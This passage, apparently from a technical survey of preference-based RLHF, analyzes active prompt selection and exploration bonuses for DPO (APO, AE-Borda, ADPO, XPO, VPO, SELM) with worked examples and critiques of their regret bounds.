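| feature difference, better minus worse | (1, 0) | (−0.5, 0.87) |
| true reward difference | 1 | 1 |
| fitted difference after 3 wins and 1 loss on ordinary prompts | 1.10 | −0.55 |

There is a 66% chance that four random labels all fall on ordinary prompts. If the better response wins three of the four comparisons, a fit with a very small penalty puts a weight of 1.10 on detail and zero on caution. The learner then picks the wrong response on the tenth prompt, where its gap is 1, so its average gap over all ten prompts is 0.1.

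APO soon stops making this mistake. Suppose it uses the unweighted matrix V with λ = 1 and labels an ordinary prompt first. The uncertainty is then 0.71 on the ordinary prompts and 0.94 on the tenth, so APO labels the tenth next. From then on it alternates between ordinary prompts and the tenth, which gets half of all labels.

Random sampling fails here only when the label budget is small. With 40 random labels, the chance of missing the tenth prompt is 1.5%. For any fixed set of prompts, this failure becomes less likely as labels accumulate. The gap in the theorem stays constant because the number of prompts N is always much larger than the number of labels T. The failure also requires that almost no other prompts share the odd prompt's features. If one prompt in a hundred shared them, 1,000 random labels would include about ten such prompts.

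With two responses per prompt, random sampling achieves an average gap roughly equal to the one APO's theorem guarantees on the worst prompt. Let Σ be the average of zzᵀ over prompts. After enough random labels, V is close to TΣ, so the average squared uncertainty is about trace(Σ·(TΣ)⁻¹) = d/T. Multiplying its square root by a width of order √d gives an average gap of order d/√T, leaving κ aside. The proven advantage of choosing prompts is therefore mostly limited to rare prompts.

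APO's theorem is uninformative in the constructed case. With N = 10,000, the cap on θ allows reward differences of up to 18.4, twice the true difference, so κ is about 10^8. After 100 labels, d√(κ/T) is 2,000, while random sampling leaves a gap of 9.2. APO would query the odd prompt by its second label, but the theorem doesn't show that this is enough.

### Experiments with small models

For language models, Das and colleagues use a simpler version of APO that selects from a fixed pool of prompts with response pairs already written, and uses V instead of H. Since V doesn't depend on the labels and the features come from a frozen model, a developer could choose every comparison before collecting any labels. The algorithm selects the most uncertain pairs in batches and updates V only between batches, so a batch can contain many near-duplicates.

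In the first experiment, Das and colleagues trained GPT-2 to write positive film reviews, with a sentiment classifier as the judge. A reward model trained on 5% of a pool of 5,000 comparisons, chosen by APO, was more accurate than one trained on a random 40%. They then trained one policy on a reward model that used 10% of the pool, chosen by APO, and another on the best reward model from random selection, which used 40%. The APO policy won 60% of the comparisons between the two policies.

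The second experiment used Gemma-2B and single-turn dialogues from Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless (HH) dataset, with a Mistral-7B reward model supplying the true reward. Both learned reward models trained on 2,000 comparisons, and the APO policy again won 60% on 2,000 test prompts. Das and colleagues built the pool of 8,000 pairs so that selection would matter. Pairs with a reward difference between −1 and 1 made up 56% of the pool, compared with about 43% of the source data.

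Both experiments measure average performance, so neither tests the theorem about the worst prompt. The average gains may come from avoiding redundant pairs, an effect the theory does not quantify.

### Rules that keep some optimism

Mehta and colleagues also choose the prompt by uncertainty, but they choose the first response optimistically. They estimate the Borda score, the probability that a response beats one drawn uniformly at random. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the response with the highest reward also has the highest Borda score. If the second response is drawn this way, each label is a noisy measurement of the first response's score, and learning from pairs reduces to an ordinary bandit problem with one action per round.

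The algorithm, AE-Borda, computes an upper and a lower bound on every score. For each prompt, it takes the highest upper bound and the highest lower bound over all responses, then picks the prompt where these two are furthest apart. It then tests the response with the highest upper bound. Optimism is useful because the goal is only to find the best response, and a response with a low upper bound cannot be the best. The final policy instead uses the lower bounds and picks the response with the highest one found in any round.

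For a linear model, the bound on AE-Borda's gap on the worst prompt is of order d·log T/√T. For a smoother but much richer class, based on the squared-exponential kernel, it is of order (log T)^(d+1)/√T. With only d = 5 input dimensions and T = 10,000 labels, this expression is about 6,000, so the bound gives no useful guarantee at realistic budgets.

Das and colleagues object that choosing the second response at random is wasteful, because the first response will almost always win and the label will carry little information. They also object to the assumption that the reward and the Borda score belong to the same simple class, because it generally fails for linear Bradley–Terry rewards. Their bound grows with √κ, while Mehta and colleagues' bound grows with κ.

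A random string of tokens is useless for comparison with a language model's response, so Mehta and colleagues draw the second response from the model being trained or its starting point. They estimate uncertainty with dropout, switching off random parts of the network and measuring how much the output varies. In eight experiments with GPT-2, Pythia-2.8B and Llama-3-8B, active selection at best improved performance by more than 13% over the baselines. They call the results "somewhat noisy" because they could run only a few repetitions.

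Verma and colleagues' Neural-ADB extends the approach to neural reward models. It chooses the prompt as APO does, using the network's gradients at initialization as features. It then picks the response with the highest predicted reward, and pairs it with the one that maximizes either an optimistic estimate of the reward or a randomly drawn estimate, as in Thompson sampling. Verma and colleagues argue that comparisons between good responses are more informative about which one is best.

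This choice invalidates the step APO's proof relies on, because the judge may not see the pair that made the prompt uncertain. Verma and colleagues instead use a theorem that the largest remaining uncertainty falls like 1/√T. Its proof requires a lower bound on how much information the comparisons add in every direction, but uses an upper bound. Suppose the first pair differs only in warmth and the next 9,999 pairs differ only in detail. With λ = 1, the uncertainty about warmth stays at 0.71, but the theorem implies it should be near 0.01. Their √(d̃/T) rate for the worst gap, where d̃ is an effective number of dimensions, is therefore unproven, and so is the claimed improvement over APO and AE-Borda.

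The evidence for Neural-ADB comes from simulations, each repeated ten times, with three artificial reward functions, 20 features and ten responses. The optimistic version had a smaller worst gap than the other methods on two of the functions and a smaller average gap on all three.

### Paying only for some labels

Ji and colleagues study a learner that receives randomly drawn prompts and must answer each one, but can decide whether to request a label. Their algorithm, APPO, picks the first response optimistically and the second at random. It skips the label if the uncertainty about the pair is below a threshold Γ.

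The margin Δ makes skipping safe. By the optimism argument, the first response's gap is at most 2w·Γ, where w is the width of the confidence set. Ji and colleagues set Γ so that this is less than Δ. But a response that is not the best has a gap of at least Δ, so the first response in every skipped round must be the best one. Labels are needed only for pairs with uncertainty above Γ. Each such comparison multiplies the determinant of V by more than 1 + Γ², so there can be only about d/Γ² of them. Since w is of order √d, Γ is of order Δ/√d, and the number of labels is of order

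d²/Δ²,

however many prompts arrive. An earlier algorithm by Sekhari and colleagues needed A³ times as many labels, where A is the number of possible responses.

With d = 1,000 and Δ = 0.1, the formula gives 10^8 labels. The d/√T bound requires the same number of comparisons to reduce the average gap to 0.1. APPO thus saves labels mainly after it has learned enough to separate the best response from the second best. This helps a system that serves users indefinitely, but does little for a developer with only 50,000 labels. APPO also requires Δ in advance. If Δ is set too high, the algorithm stops requesting labels while it is still making mistakes.

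ADPO, the version for language models, measures uncertainty differently. It collects a label when the model's implied rewards for the two responses differ by less than 1.5, meaning the model gives the likely winner a probability below 82%. (The printed formula has the inequality reversed, but the label counts fit this reading.) For other pairs, it trains on the model's own prediction as if it were a label. A model can assign a high probability to the wrong response in a pair unlike anything it was trained on, so ADPO may skip the comparisons that would correct the model. Ji and colleagues say that their theory does not apply directly to ADPO.

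They tested ADPO on the seven-billion-parameter Zephyr model and measured its average score on six benchmarks:

| Training | Labels | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 57.29 |
| DPO | 62,000 | 58.66 |
| DPO, stopped early | 35,700 | 58.60 |
| ADPO | 32,000 | 59.01 |
| ADPO without its own predictions as labels | 38,000–43,000 | 58.44–58.50 |

Ordinary DPO scores almost as well when it stops after 35,700 labels as it does with the full set, so halving the labels is not much of an achievement on this dataset. ADPO scores higher only when it also trains on its own predictions. Without them, it does slightly worse than the shortened DPO run despite using more labels. Its lead also depends on one benchmark, TruthfulQA, where it scores 45.5 against 41.9 for full DPO. On the other five benchmarks, ADPO averages 61.7 and full DPO averages 62.0.

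### Choosing between models instead of responses

Prompt routing sends each prompt to whichever of several language models is likely to answer it best. In *Policy Learning via Active Preference Collection with Applications to AI Prompt Routing*, Roy, Ren and Yu (2026) ask how to learn a routing policy from T comparisons. Prompts arrive at random, and the learner chooses which two models a judge compares.

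Roy and colleagues' rule samples each pair of models in proportion to m(1 − m), where m is the estimated probability that one beats the other on that prompt. An even match has a weight of 0.25 and a 90–10 match has 0.09, so the rule samples the even match 2.8 times as often. This weight measures uncertainty about the next label, whereas APO uses uncertainty about the reward difference. After 1,000 comparisons have shown that two models are evenly matched, APO would choose other comparisons, but this rule would keep comparing the same two. It also samples two equally bad models often. Roy and colleagues acknowledge that the rule ignores how many comparisons a pair already has and never eliminates poor models.

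The final policy's suboptimality gap, averaged over prompts, is provably of order √(D/T), where D measures how flexibly the class of routing policies can assign models to prompts. A matching lower bound shows that no method can improve on this order in the worst case. The proof also covers preferences that violate the Bradley–Terry model, using scores from the closest Bradley–Terry fit. It assumes that no model wins too predictably and that the estimated win probabilities converge fast enough.

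These bounds do not show that uniform sampling is slower. Uniform sampling also gives every pair a fixed chance of selection, so it presumably reaches the same rate with a different constant. The constants in the upper and lower bounds are too far apart to show which rule is better. With five models and win probabilities between 10% and 90%, they differ by a factor in the billions.

The case for the rule is therefore experimental. In simulations of 1,000 rounds, the rule often had a smaller gap than uniform sampling. Saha's Maximum-Informative-Pair and a form of Thompson sampling, both designed to limit regret during learning, sometimes did worse than uniform sampling. Roy and colleagues then replayed three datasets of real comparisons, with each prompt's category as the context. On MT-Bench, with six models and 100 labels, the policy learned with the rule agreed with nearly 80% of held-out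 judgments, while the one learned with uniform sampling was barely better than chance. The gain was also large on about 33,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena. On newer LMArena data with five leading models, neither rule did much better than chance after 300 labels. Roy and colleagues suggest that these models are too close in quality for broad categories to separate them. In that case, the rule treats nearly all pairs alike, much as uniform sampling does.

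### What a reduced gap means

None of these gap bounds falls faster than 1/√T, which random sampling can also achieve on average. The improvements that the papers report are of different kinds:

| Work | Gap in the theory | What improves |
|---|---|---|
| Das and colleagues | final policy, worst prompt | a better rate than random prompts when prompts far outnumber labels; a smaller constant than AE-Borda, √κ instead of κ; 60% win rates in two experiments |
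| Mehta and colleagues | final policy, worst prompt | a known rate, now under a stricter measure; noisy measured gains |
| Ji and colleagues | regret, first response only | fewer labels over a long run, if the margin is known; a benchmark gain that depends on the model's own predictions |
| Verma and colleagues | final policy, worst prompt | a smaller factor in the bound, not yet proved; measured gains in simulations |
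| Roy and colleagues | final policy, average prompt | the best possible rate, with no proof that uniform sampling misses it; large measured gains on two of three datasets |

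## Adding an exploration bonus to direct preference optimization

The optimistic algorithms described so far need an estimate of how uncertain a reward difference is, and only rough substitutes are available for a large network. In May 2024, three groups independently proposed methods that achieve optimism without this estimate by adding one term to the DPO loss. Among policies that fit the labels about equally well, the new loss is lowest for one under which some response could still be very good.

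Xie and colleagues call their method XPO, for Exploratory Preference Optimization. Mei, Goshvadi and colleagues (2024) presented VPO in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, and Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024) presented SELM in *Self-Exploring Language Models*. The bonus is nearly the same in all three. They differ more in which policies generate the two responses, and this choice greatly affects the guarantees.

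### How online DPO can miss the best response

Online DPO draws both responses from the current policy, so it explores only passively. Xie and colleagues show that this can perform very poorly, using an example with one prompt and two responses. The good response has a reward of 1 and the mediocre one has a reward of 1/2. The reference policy gives the good response with probability ε = exp(−1/(8β)), and the learner chooses between two policies, π_ref and π∗.

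In the first round, both draws are almost certainly the mediocre response. Comparing a response with itself adds log 2 to the DPO loss under any policy, because the two log-ratios cancel. The loss is therefore the same for π_ref and π∗, so the learner may keep π_ref. If it does, the next round repeats the first.

Each round includes the good response with probability at most 2ε, so there is about a 37% chance that it never appears in 1/(2ε) rounds. If it never appears, the gap stays above 1/8 throughout. A policy that always gives the good response has a reward of 1 and a KL penalty of β·log(1/ε) = 1/8, so J(π∗) is at least 7/8, while J(π_ref) is (1 + ε)/2.

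| β | Probability of the good response under π_ref | Rounds that online DPO can waste, ½·exp(1/(8β)) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 8% | 6 |
| 0.02 | 0.2% | 259 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 268,000 | 134,000 |
| 0.005 | 1 in 72 billion | 36 billion |

*Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) reports that the best β for InstructGPT was about 0.01 to 0.02. This range is only roughly comparable with values of β in other settings, because the effect of β depends on the scale of the rewards.

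The proof breaks the tie between π_ref and π∗ in the least favorable way, by choosing π_ref. This is realistic in that gradient training that starts at π_ref would also stay there, because a constant loss has zero gradient. The example's use of only one prompt is less realistic, since a real model might learn from other prompts what makes a response good.

Larger batches do not change the exponential dependence on 1/β, and Xie and colleagues note that the same argument applies to iterative and offline DPO. They also distinguish this failure from the usual complaint that DPO trains on other models' responses, because here the current policy generates every response and the learner still makes no progress. The result is consistent with the exp(1/β) factor in the bound Wu and colleagues proved for greedy sampling.

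### The XPO loss

XPO changes two things in online DPO. One round goes as follows:

1. Draw a prompt x, a response a from the current policy π_t, and a comparison response b from π_ref.
2. Ask the judge which is better, and add the labeled pair to the data.
3. Choose as π_{t+1} the policy in the class Π that minimizes

α·Σ_i log π(b_i|x_i) + (the DPO loss over all pairs so far).

The first term, the bonus, lowers the probability of every past comparison response, including those that won. After T rounds, XPO returns whichever of its policies has the highest value on validation data.

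In the two-response example with β = 0.01, the optimal policy π∗ gives the mediocre response with probability e^−37.5. After one uninformative comparison, the DPO loss is still log 2 for both policies, but the bonus is 37.5α lower for π∗. XPO therefore switches to π∗ for any α above zero, and in the second round it compares the good response with the mediocre one.

### Why a lower log-probability is optimistic

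The new term contains no reward and no uncertainty, so its connection with optimism takes some work to see. It comes from the formula that DPO uses to recover a reward r from its optimal policy π_r:

r(x, a) = β·log(π_r(a|x)/π_ref(a|x)) + V(r),

where V(r) = β·log Z is the KL-regularized value of π_r under r. If we again set the reference policy's average reward to zero, averaging both sides over that policy's responses gives

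V(r) = −β·E[log π_r(a|x) − log π_ref(a|x)], with a drawn from π_ref.

The term with log π_ref is constant, so lowering the average log-probability of the reference policy's responses is the same as raising V(r). A policy that rarely gives those responses is optimal only if much better responses exist.

For the earlier prompt, π_ref gives responses A, B and C with probabilities of 70%, 25% and 5%. Suppose β = 0.25 and the judge has compared only A with B, often enough to show that B's reward is 0.5 higher. The reward of C is still unknown.

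| Reward of C, relative to A | Optimal policy: A, B, C | V(r) | Average log-probability of reference responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27%, 71%, 2% | 0.11 | −1.20 |
| 1 | 13%, 35%, 52% | 0.24 | −1.71 |
| 2 | 0.5%, 1%, 98% | 1.03 | −4.87 |

The three policies have the same DPO loss because they agree about A and B. The bonus selects the last one or, more generally, the policy in the class with the highest implied reward for C. The next round almost certainly samples C. If C's true advantage over A is 1, C beats A 73% of the time instead of the 88% implied by the last row, and further labels correct the estimate.

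Li and Yan connect this to confidence sets. Maximizing the likelihood plus αV(r) is the Lagrangian form of maximizing V(r) over a confidence set, which contains all rewards whose likelihood is close to the maximum. The weight α replaces the set's width, so the learner never has to construct the set.

Choosing α is delicate because the bonus and the DPO loss both grow with the number of rounds. Suppose the response that π_ref almost never gives were worse by 0.5. The optimistic policy's DPO loss would then be about 0.09 higher per comparison than π_ref's, but the policy would gain 37.5α per round from the bonus. With α above 0.0025, the learner would keep giving the worse response no matter how many labels it collected. The theorem for XPO sets α in proportion to β/√T, but the formula also includes the coverability of the policy class. Nobody knows this value for a language model, so developers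 have to tune α.

### Coverability

Any exploration guarantee needs a limit on how many new responses the learner might have to try. For XPO that limit is coverability. Imagine someone who could choose the best possible distribution μ for collecting data. The coverability of a policy class is

C_cov = min over μ of max over π and a of π(a)/μ(a),

written here for a single prompt. If C_cov is 10, some distribution gives every response at least a tenth of the probability that any policy in the class gives it.

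For one prompt, the minimum, C_cov, is the sum over all responses of the highest probability that any policy assigns to each response. The best μ is proportional to those highest probabilities. With several prompts, the sum is averaged over prompts.

Coverage is the same comparison with π_ref in place of μ. In the two-response example at β = 0.01, the largest ratio of π∗ to π_ref is about 268,000, whereas C_cov is 2. A bound that depends on coverage is therefore useless there, unlike one that depends on coverability. The example illustrates the case for deliberate exploration, because the responses are easy to cover but the reference policy happens not to cover them.

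C_cov cannot exceed the number of policies in the class or the number of responses, but neither limit is very useful for language models. If the weights could be set to make the model always give any chosen one of the 10^470 possible responses, C_cov would be 10^470. Xie and colleagues expect smaller values when the policies in the class are similar to each other or spread their probability over many responses.

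### The guarantee for XPO

The theorem assumes that labels follow the Bradley–Terry model with rewards between 0 and R_max. It makes two further assumptions about the class Π. The first is realizability, meaning that Π contains π∗. The second bounds the density ratios: for every policy in Π and every response,

|log(π(a|x)/π_ref(a|x))| ≤ V_max/β.

For policies that are optimal for some reward in the allowed range, V_max is about R_max. With α set as the theorem prescribes, the returned policy satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

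J(π∗) − J(π̂) ≤ c·(V_max + R_max)·e^(2R_max)·√( C_cov·log(|Π|T/δ)·(log T)² / T ),

where c is an absolute constant and |Π| is the number of policies in the class.

The 1/√T rate is standard for optimistic algorithms. The bound is new in having no explicit factor of exp(1/β) while covering classes far more general than linear rewards. β can therefore shrink as T grows, which turns a bound on the KL-regularized gap into a useful bound on lost reward.

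The factor e^(2R_max), which acts as the curvature constant, remains. The number of comparisons grows with the square of this factor, so raising R_max from 1 to 5 multiplies the comparisons by about nine million. Xie and colleagues regard this dependence as intrinsic to the Bradley–Terry model, though the later algorithm of Chen and colleagues avoids it.

The bound is loose in the two-response example, where C_cov is 2, |Π| is 2, V_max is 0.375 and R_max is 1. With c = 1 and δ = 0.05, the bound falls to 1/8 only after about 100 million rounds, but XPO finds π∗ after one round. Online DPO's lower bound exceeds 100 million rounds only when β is below about 0.0065. For larger β, the two theorems do not prove that XPO needs fewer labels than online DPO, even in this example, which was built to separate them.

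A more general version of the theorem replaces C_cov with a measure, similar to the eluder dimension, of how often a fitted policy can still be wrong about new pairs. For linear rewards with d features, this measure and log|Π| are both of order d, so the gap is of order R_max·e^(2R_max)·d/√T. The d/√T rate matches that of the confidence-set methods.

The result also holds when each token counts as a separate action, provided that nothing random happens between tokens. The identity between rewards and log-ratios does not hold when an action's outcome is random, as when an agent's tools sometimes fail at random. Xie and colleagues therefore do not expect the DPO loss to work in such settings without changes.

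### The regret decomposition

The proof starts from an exact identity. For any policy π and any other policy ν,

J(π∗) − J(π) = β·E_ν[log π − log π∗] + E_π[β·log(π/π_ref) − r∗] − E_ν[β·log(π/π_ref) − r∗],

where E_ν means an average over responses drawn from ν. The derivation is short. By definition J(π) is −E_π[β·log(π/π_ref) − r∗]. The value J(π∗) equals r∗ − β·log(π∗/π_ref) on every single response, so it can be averaged over ν as well as over π∗. Adding and subtracting E_ν[β·log π] gives the identity.

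XPO uses it with ν = π_ref. The first term is then how far the value implied by π falls short of the true optimal value, with both measured relative to the reference policy. The last two terms together are the error in the predicted reward difference between a response from π and one from π_ref.

In the earlier example with good, fair and poor responses, the learned policy had a gap of 0.0528. In the identity, this is the sum of 0.0214 from the first term and 0.0314 from the prediction error. The first term is positive because the learner underestimated the good response. For a sufficiently optimistic learner, that term would be zero or negative, so the gap would be at most the prediction error.

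The prediction error concerns the same kind of pair that XPO sends to the judge, with one response from π_t and one from π_ref. But π_t was fitted to pairs from earlier policies, and it may now favor responses that those policies rarely gave. Coverability limits how often that can happen. A response counts as new until the probabilities that past policies gave it add up to C_cov·μ(a). While it is new, it can receive at most 2·C_cov·μ(a) in total, since the last policy to give it adds at most C_cov·μ(a). Summed over all responses, this bound is 2·C_cov. With C_cov = 2, the policies can give new responses at most four rounds' worth of probability, however long the loop runs.

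Once a response is no longer new, accuracy on past pairs carries over to it, with an overhead of order C_cov·log T over the whole run. This bound replaces the determinant used for linear rewards.

The remaining step is to show that π_t both does well on past pairs and is optimistic. The argument uses the sum of the first term and β/α times the squared prediction error on past pairs. Both parts are zero for π∗, so the sum is at most zero for any policy that minimizes it. The XPO loss estimates this sum from samples, with the DPO loss in place of the squared error. Replacing averages with samples introduces log|Π|, and converting errors in win probability into errors in reward introduces e^(2R_max). Choosing α to balance the terms gives the rate.

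### Minimizing the loss exactly

Every step above assumes that π_{t+1} exactly minimizes the XPO loss. This is a strong requirement because the loss is not convex in general. Even for linear rewards, where the DPO loss is convex in the weights, log π(b|x) is concave, and adding a concave term can create local minima that are not global. Xie and colleagues expect the problem to become harder as β approaches zero, which is also where exploration matters most. When β is large compared with R_max, the loss becomes convex.

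The two-response example shows how slow optimization can be. Suppose the policy has one free parameter, the log-odds of the mediocre response over the good one. When the data contain only mediocre responses, the slope of log π(b) in this parameter is the current probability of the good response, which is 1 in 268,000 at β = 0.01. The objective is nearly flat between π_ref and its distant minimum. Plain gradient descent from π_ref therefore needs a number of steps proportional to 1/ε, the same exponential quantity that determined how many rounds online DPO wasted. These steps require computation rather than labels, and an optimizer that rescales small gradients would move faster, but the theorem gives no guarantee about the speed of either method.

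The bonus also has no lower limit without the bound on density ratios, since log π(b|x) can fall forever. Xie and colleagues tested the bonus in their experiments, but not the algorithm in the theorem. They clipped the log-ratios in the bonus to between −500 and 500, and lowered α from 10^−5 to 5 × 10^−6 and then to zero over three iterations. They also drew both responses from the current policy, although they warn in the paper that this can prevent exploration at small β even when π_ref has good coverage.

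### VPO and the calibration policy

VPO reaches almost the same loss from the reward side. Mei and colleagues fit a reward by minimizing

−(log-likelihood of the labels) − α·V(r),

an old idea from control theory known as reward-biased maximum likelihood. To fix the level of r, they require the average reward under a fixed calibration policy π_cal to be zero. Repeating the derivation above with π_cal in place of π_ref turns the objective into the DPO loss plus

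αβ·E[log π(a|x)], with a drawn from π_cal.

The bonus lowers the probability of responses that the calibration policy tends to generate. When π_cal = π_ref, it is the same as XPO's bonus, except that α is scaled differently and an average replaces the samples.

Reversing the sign of the bonus gives a pessimistic method for offline data. This method raises the probability of the calibration policy's responses, which serves the same purpose as subtracting uncertainty from the fitted rewards, the remedy that Zhu and colleagues studied. For linear rewards, Mei and colleagues prove that the offline gap shrinks at a rate of 1/√N, where N is the number of comparisons, if the comparisons cover the feature space well enough.

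In the online setting, VPO draws both responses from π_t. Suppose, in the earlier table with responses A, B and C, that the learner has just adopted the policy that gives C 98% of the time. A label is useful for learning about C only if the pair contains C and another response. This happens in 3% of rounds when both responses come from π_t, but in 93% when the second comes from π_ref, as in XPO.

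When π_cal = π_ref, VPO's regret bound is of order exp(2C + C/β)·√(dT), where C here caps the length of the weight vector. With C = 1, the exponential factor is about 163,000 at β = 0.1 and 2 × 10^44 at β = 0.01. Li and Yan prove that an exponential delay can actually occur with VPO's sampling, and that pairing π_t with a poor fixed policy also has an exponential worst case.

Mei and colleagues also ran two small simulations, where exact uncertainty would have been easy to compute. One had ten responses with random rewards and the other had fifty responses described by ten features, with five comparisons per iteration and 50 repetitions. With a well-chosen α, VPO had slightly higher regret than plain maximum likelihood in the first 100 iterations but lower total regret in the long run, as one would expect if early exploration improves later choices.

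### SELM

SELM starts with a simpler objective that picks, from the reward functions that fit the labels, one whose maximum reward over responses is largest. Zhang and colleagues then measure that reward relative to the reference policy's responses and add the KL penalty, which again gives the DPO loss plus αβ·E[log π(a|x)], with a drawn from π_ref.

They argue that this bonus steers the model toward responses with high potential reward, while DPO favors unfamiliar responses indiscriminately. As part of the argument, they rewrite the bonus's gradient as an average over the model's own responses, each weighted by exp(−r̂/β), where r̂ = β·log(π/π_ref) is the implied reward. Training therefore pushes hardest against responses with low implied reward. But that weight equals π_ref/π, so a response has a low implied reward exactly when the reference policy produces it more often than the model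 does.

A theorem in the paper has the same limitation. It states that the bonus lowers the probability of responses from a policy chosen to minimize implied reward, but solving for that policy gives π_ref itself. The bonus therefore moves probability away from π_ref's responses, and where that probability goes depends on the rest of the loss and how the network generalizes. Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, go further and argue that the bonus in VPO and SELM does not favor responses that are rare under π_ref.

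The practical algorithm builds pairs differently from the theoretical version. It splits an existing preference dataset into three parts, one per iteration. For each prompt, the current model writes one new response, a ranking model ranks it against the two responses already in the dataset, and the best and worst of the three become the training pair. If the new response ranks in the middle, neither response in the pair comes from the current model. After each iteration, the trained model becomes the new π_ref, so the bonus pushes each model away from its predecessor's responses rather than the original model's.

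The regret theorem for SELM concerns a different algorithm, close to XPO, and Zhang and colleagues say plainly that its proof technique is not new. It bounds regret by a constant times

√( d_P·exp(2R_max)·T·log(|Π|/δ) ),

where d_P is a complexity measure of order d for linear rewards. Here R_max bounds |log(π/π_ref)| directly, without XPO's division by β. In the two-response example at β = 0.01 that log-ratio reaches 37.5, so the factor under the root is e^75. As stated, the theorem brings back the exponential dependence on 1/β that XPO avoids. This may be an accident of notation, since the proof follows XPO's.

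| Method | Bonus lowers the probability of responses from | Pair in the analyzed algorithm | Exponential factor in the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| XPO | π_ref | π_t and π_ref | e^(2R_max) |
| VPO | any fixed π_cal | π_t twice | exp(2C + C/β) |
| SELM | π_ref | close to XPO's | e^(R_max), with R_max a bound on the log-ratio |

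## Where exploration bonuses fail, and proposed repairs

A bonus changes which policy the learner adopts, but the judge sees only the pair of responses that the sampling rule supplies. If that pair can't expose a mistaken guess, the learner keeps it. Li and Yan construct two problems in which this happens, one for VPO, which draws both responses from the current policy, and one for XPO's sampling rule, which always pairs a response from the current policy with one from the reference policy.

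### When VPO compares two poor responses

The VPO example has one prompt and three responses, where A has reward 1 and B and C have reward 0. The reference policy and VPO's initial policy both give each response probability 1/3. VPO computes its bonus relative to a calibration policy that gives A a probability above 1/2.

The first pair leaves out A with probability 4/9, in which case its label carries no information about A. The bonus favors reward functions under which the best achievable value is far above the calibration policy's average reward. Because the calibration policy mostly gives A, the learner gets the largest bonus by assigning A the lowest allowed reward and B or C the highest, R_max. The resulting policy gives A with probability at most 1/(2 + exp(R_max/β)), so the next pair almost certainly leaves out A again, and no label contradicts the learner's guess.

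With R_max = 1 and β = 0.1, that probability is 1 in 22,028. Over 11,013 rounds the learner draws about 22,000 responses, and there is a 37% chance that none of them is A. Li and Yan prove more generally that, for any positive bonus weight, if R_max/β is at least 3, then with probability at least 4/(9e), or 16%, the KL-regularized gap is at least 1/2 in every round from the second up to round exp(R_max/β)/2. In the numerical example, the gap is above 0.9.

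Here R_max is the highest reward the learner considers possible, which may exceed any response's true reward. Setting R_max to 2 in the same problem would increase the delay from 11,000 rounds to 243 million.

The example is consistent with VPO's regret bound, which contains a factor exponential in 1/β, and it shows that this factor is not just the result of a loose proof. But the example requires a calibration policy that already favors the best response, and the bonus then pushes the learner away from that response. With a uniform calibration policy, the bonus would favor A once the labels had shown B and C to be about equal. VPO's implementation replaces the calibration policy with rejected responses, which will seldom be the best ones.

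### When every comparison is too easy

A natural fix is to draw the second response from the calibration policy. XPO does this, using π_ref both for calibration and to sample the second response. In the example above, A would appear as the second response in a third of the rounds, and the learner would soon observe it winning.

Li and Yan respond with another problem. A weak response has reward 0, a good one R_max − 2 and the best one R_max. The reference policy gives the good and the best response with probability 1/m each and the weak one otherwise. With R_max = 10, m = 10,000 and β = 0.1, the best response beats the weak one 99.995% of the time, and the good one beats it 99.97% of the time. As long as both keep winning, the labels don't distinguish them. The bonus raises both reward estimates to the cap of 10, and the policy divides its probability equally between the two responses. Its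 average reward is 9, and its KL-regularized gap is 0.93.

In a direct comparison, the best response would beat the good one 88% of the time, so a few dozen labels would be enough to tell which is better. But the reference policy produces one of these two responses in only one round in 5,000. Otherwise, the learner has to wait for one of them to lose to the weak response, which takes about 5,000 rounds on average.

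The theorem states that, if β ≤ 1 and m ≤ exp(R_max/β), then with probability at least 1/64 the gap stays at 0.01 or more until round m or round exp(R_max)/2, whichever comes first. This probability is small, and most runs of the numerical example would escape before round 10,000, but only after using thousands of labels on a question that dozens could settle.

This result is compatible with XPO's guarantee, which Xie and colleagues state with a factor of e^(2R_max). At R_max = 10, and with the constant in the theorem set to 1, their bound on the gap exceeds the whole range of rewards until the loop has run for e^40 rounds, or about 2 × 10^17. A delay of 10,000 rounds is well within that period. The delay doesn't grow without limit as β shrinks, so XPO still avoids the exponential dependence on 1/β. But the example shows that some of the exponential dependence on R_max is real when the comparison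 policy is fixed and poor. The number of rounds needed could be anywhere between e^(R_max) and e^(4R_max).

### Measuring the bonus against the latest policy

Li and Yan repair both problems by letting the calibration policy change. Round t has three steps:

1. Draw one response from the previous policy π_{t−1} and one from the current policy π_t, and ask the judge to compare them.
2. Choose the reward function r that maximizes the log-likelihood of all labels plus α_t times the bonus, which is V(r) minus the average reward of π_t under r.
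3. Let π_{t+1} be the KL-regularized optimal policy for that reward.

Suppose, in the VPO example, that π_t produces only B and C, and the labels show that the two are about equal. Raising the estimates for B and C also raises the average reward of π_t, so it adds almost no bonus, while raising the estimate for A adds a large one. The next policy moves to A, and the next pair compares A with B or C. In the other example, once two successive policies both favor the good and the best response, about half the rounds compare those two.

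The regret proof is shorter than XPO's because it needs no coverability argument. Optimism bounds each round's gap by a likelihood term plus the error in the estimated reward difference between a response from π_t and one from π_{t−1}. The judge compares such a pair in the same round. With A possible responses there are fewer than A² pairs, and each can remain badly estimated for only a limited number of comparisons.

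Pairs with a large reward difference are the hard case because their labels carry little information. Under the KL formula, the odds that a policy gives the worse response instead of the better one are the reference policy's odds multiplied by exp(−difference/β). With an estimated difference of 5 and β = 0.1, the multiplier is 2 × 10^−22, so the learner almost never compares such pairs unless the reference policy overwhelmingly favors the worse response.

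An assumption limits how often that can happen. Whenever the judge prefers one response to another by odds of at least τ to 1, the reference policy must give the preferred response at least 1/m times the probability of the other. Li and Yan then bound the regret by

(τ + m^β · T^((β+1)/(β+2))) · (a polynomial in A, R_max and log T).

For m = 10,000 and β = 0.1, the factor m^β is only about 2.5. If the opponent is a fixed reference policy, the lower bound on regret grows in proportion to m, up to the limit set by exp(R_max).

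The exponent of T is 1/2 when β = 0, 0.52 when β = 0.1 and 2/3 when β = 1. Ignoring the other factors, the average gap after a million rounds is 0.001, 0.0014 and 0.01, so the slower rate makes little difference at the small β that developers use. Li and Yan conjecture that no algorithm can remove the exponential factors without accepting a slower rate in T. Their reasoning, that a stronger pull toward the reference policy slows learning, doesn't hold everywhere. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 1, the greedy loop that Wu and colleagues analyze has regret that grows only like log T, and exp(1/β) is only 2.7.

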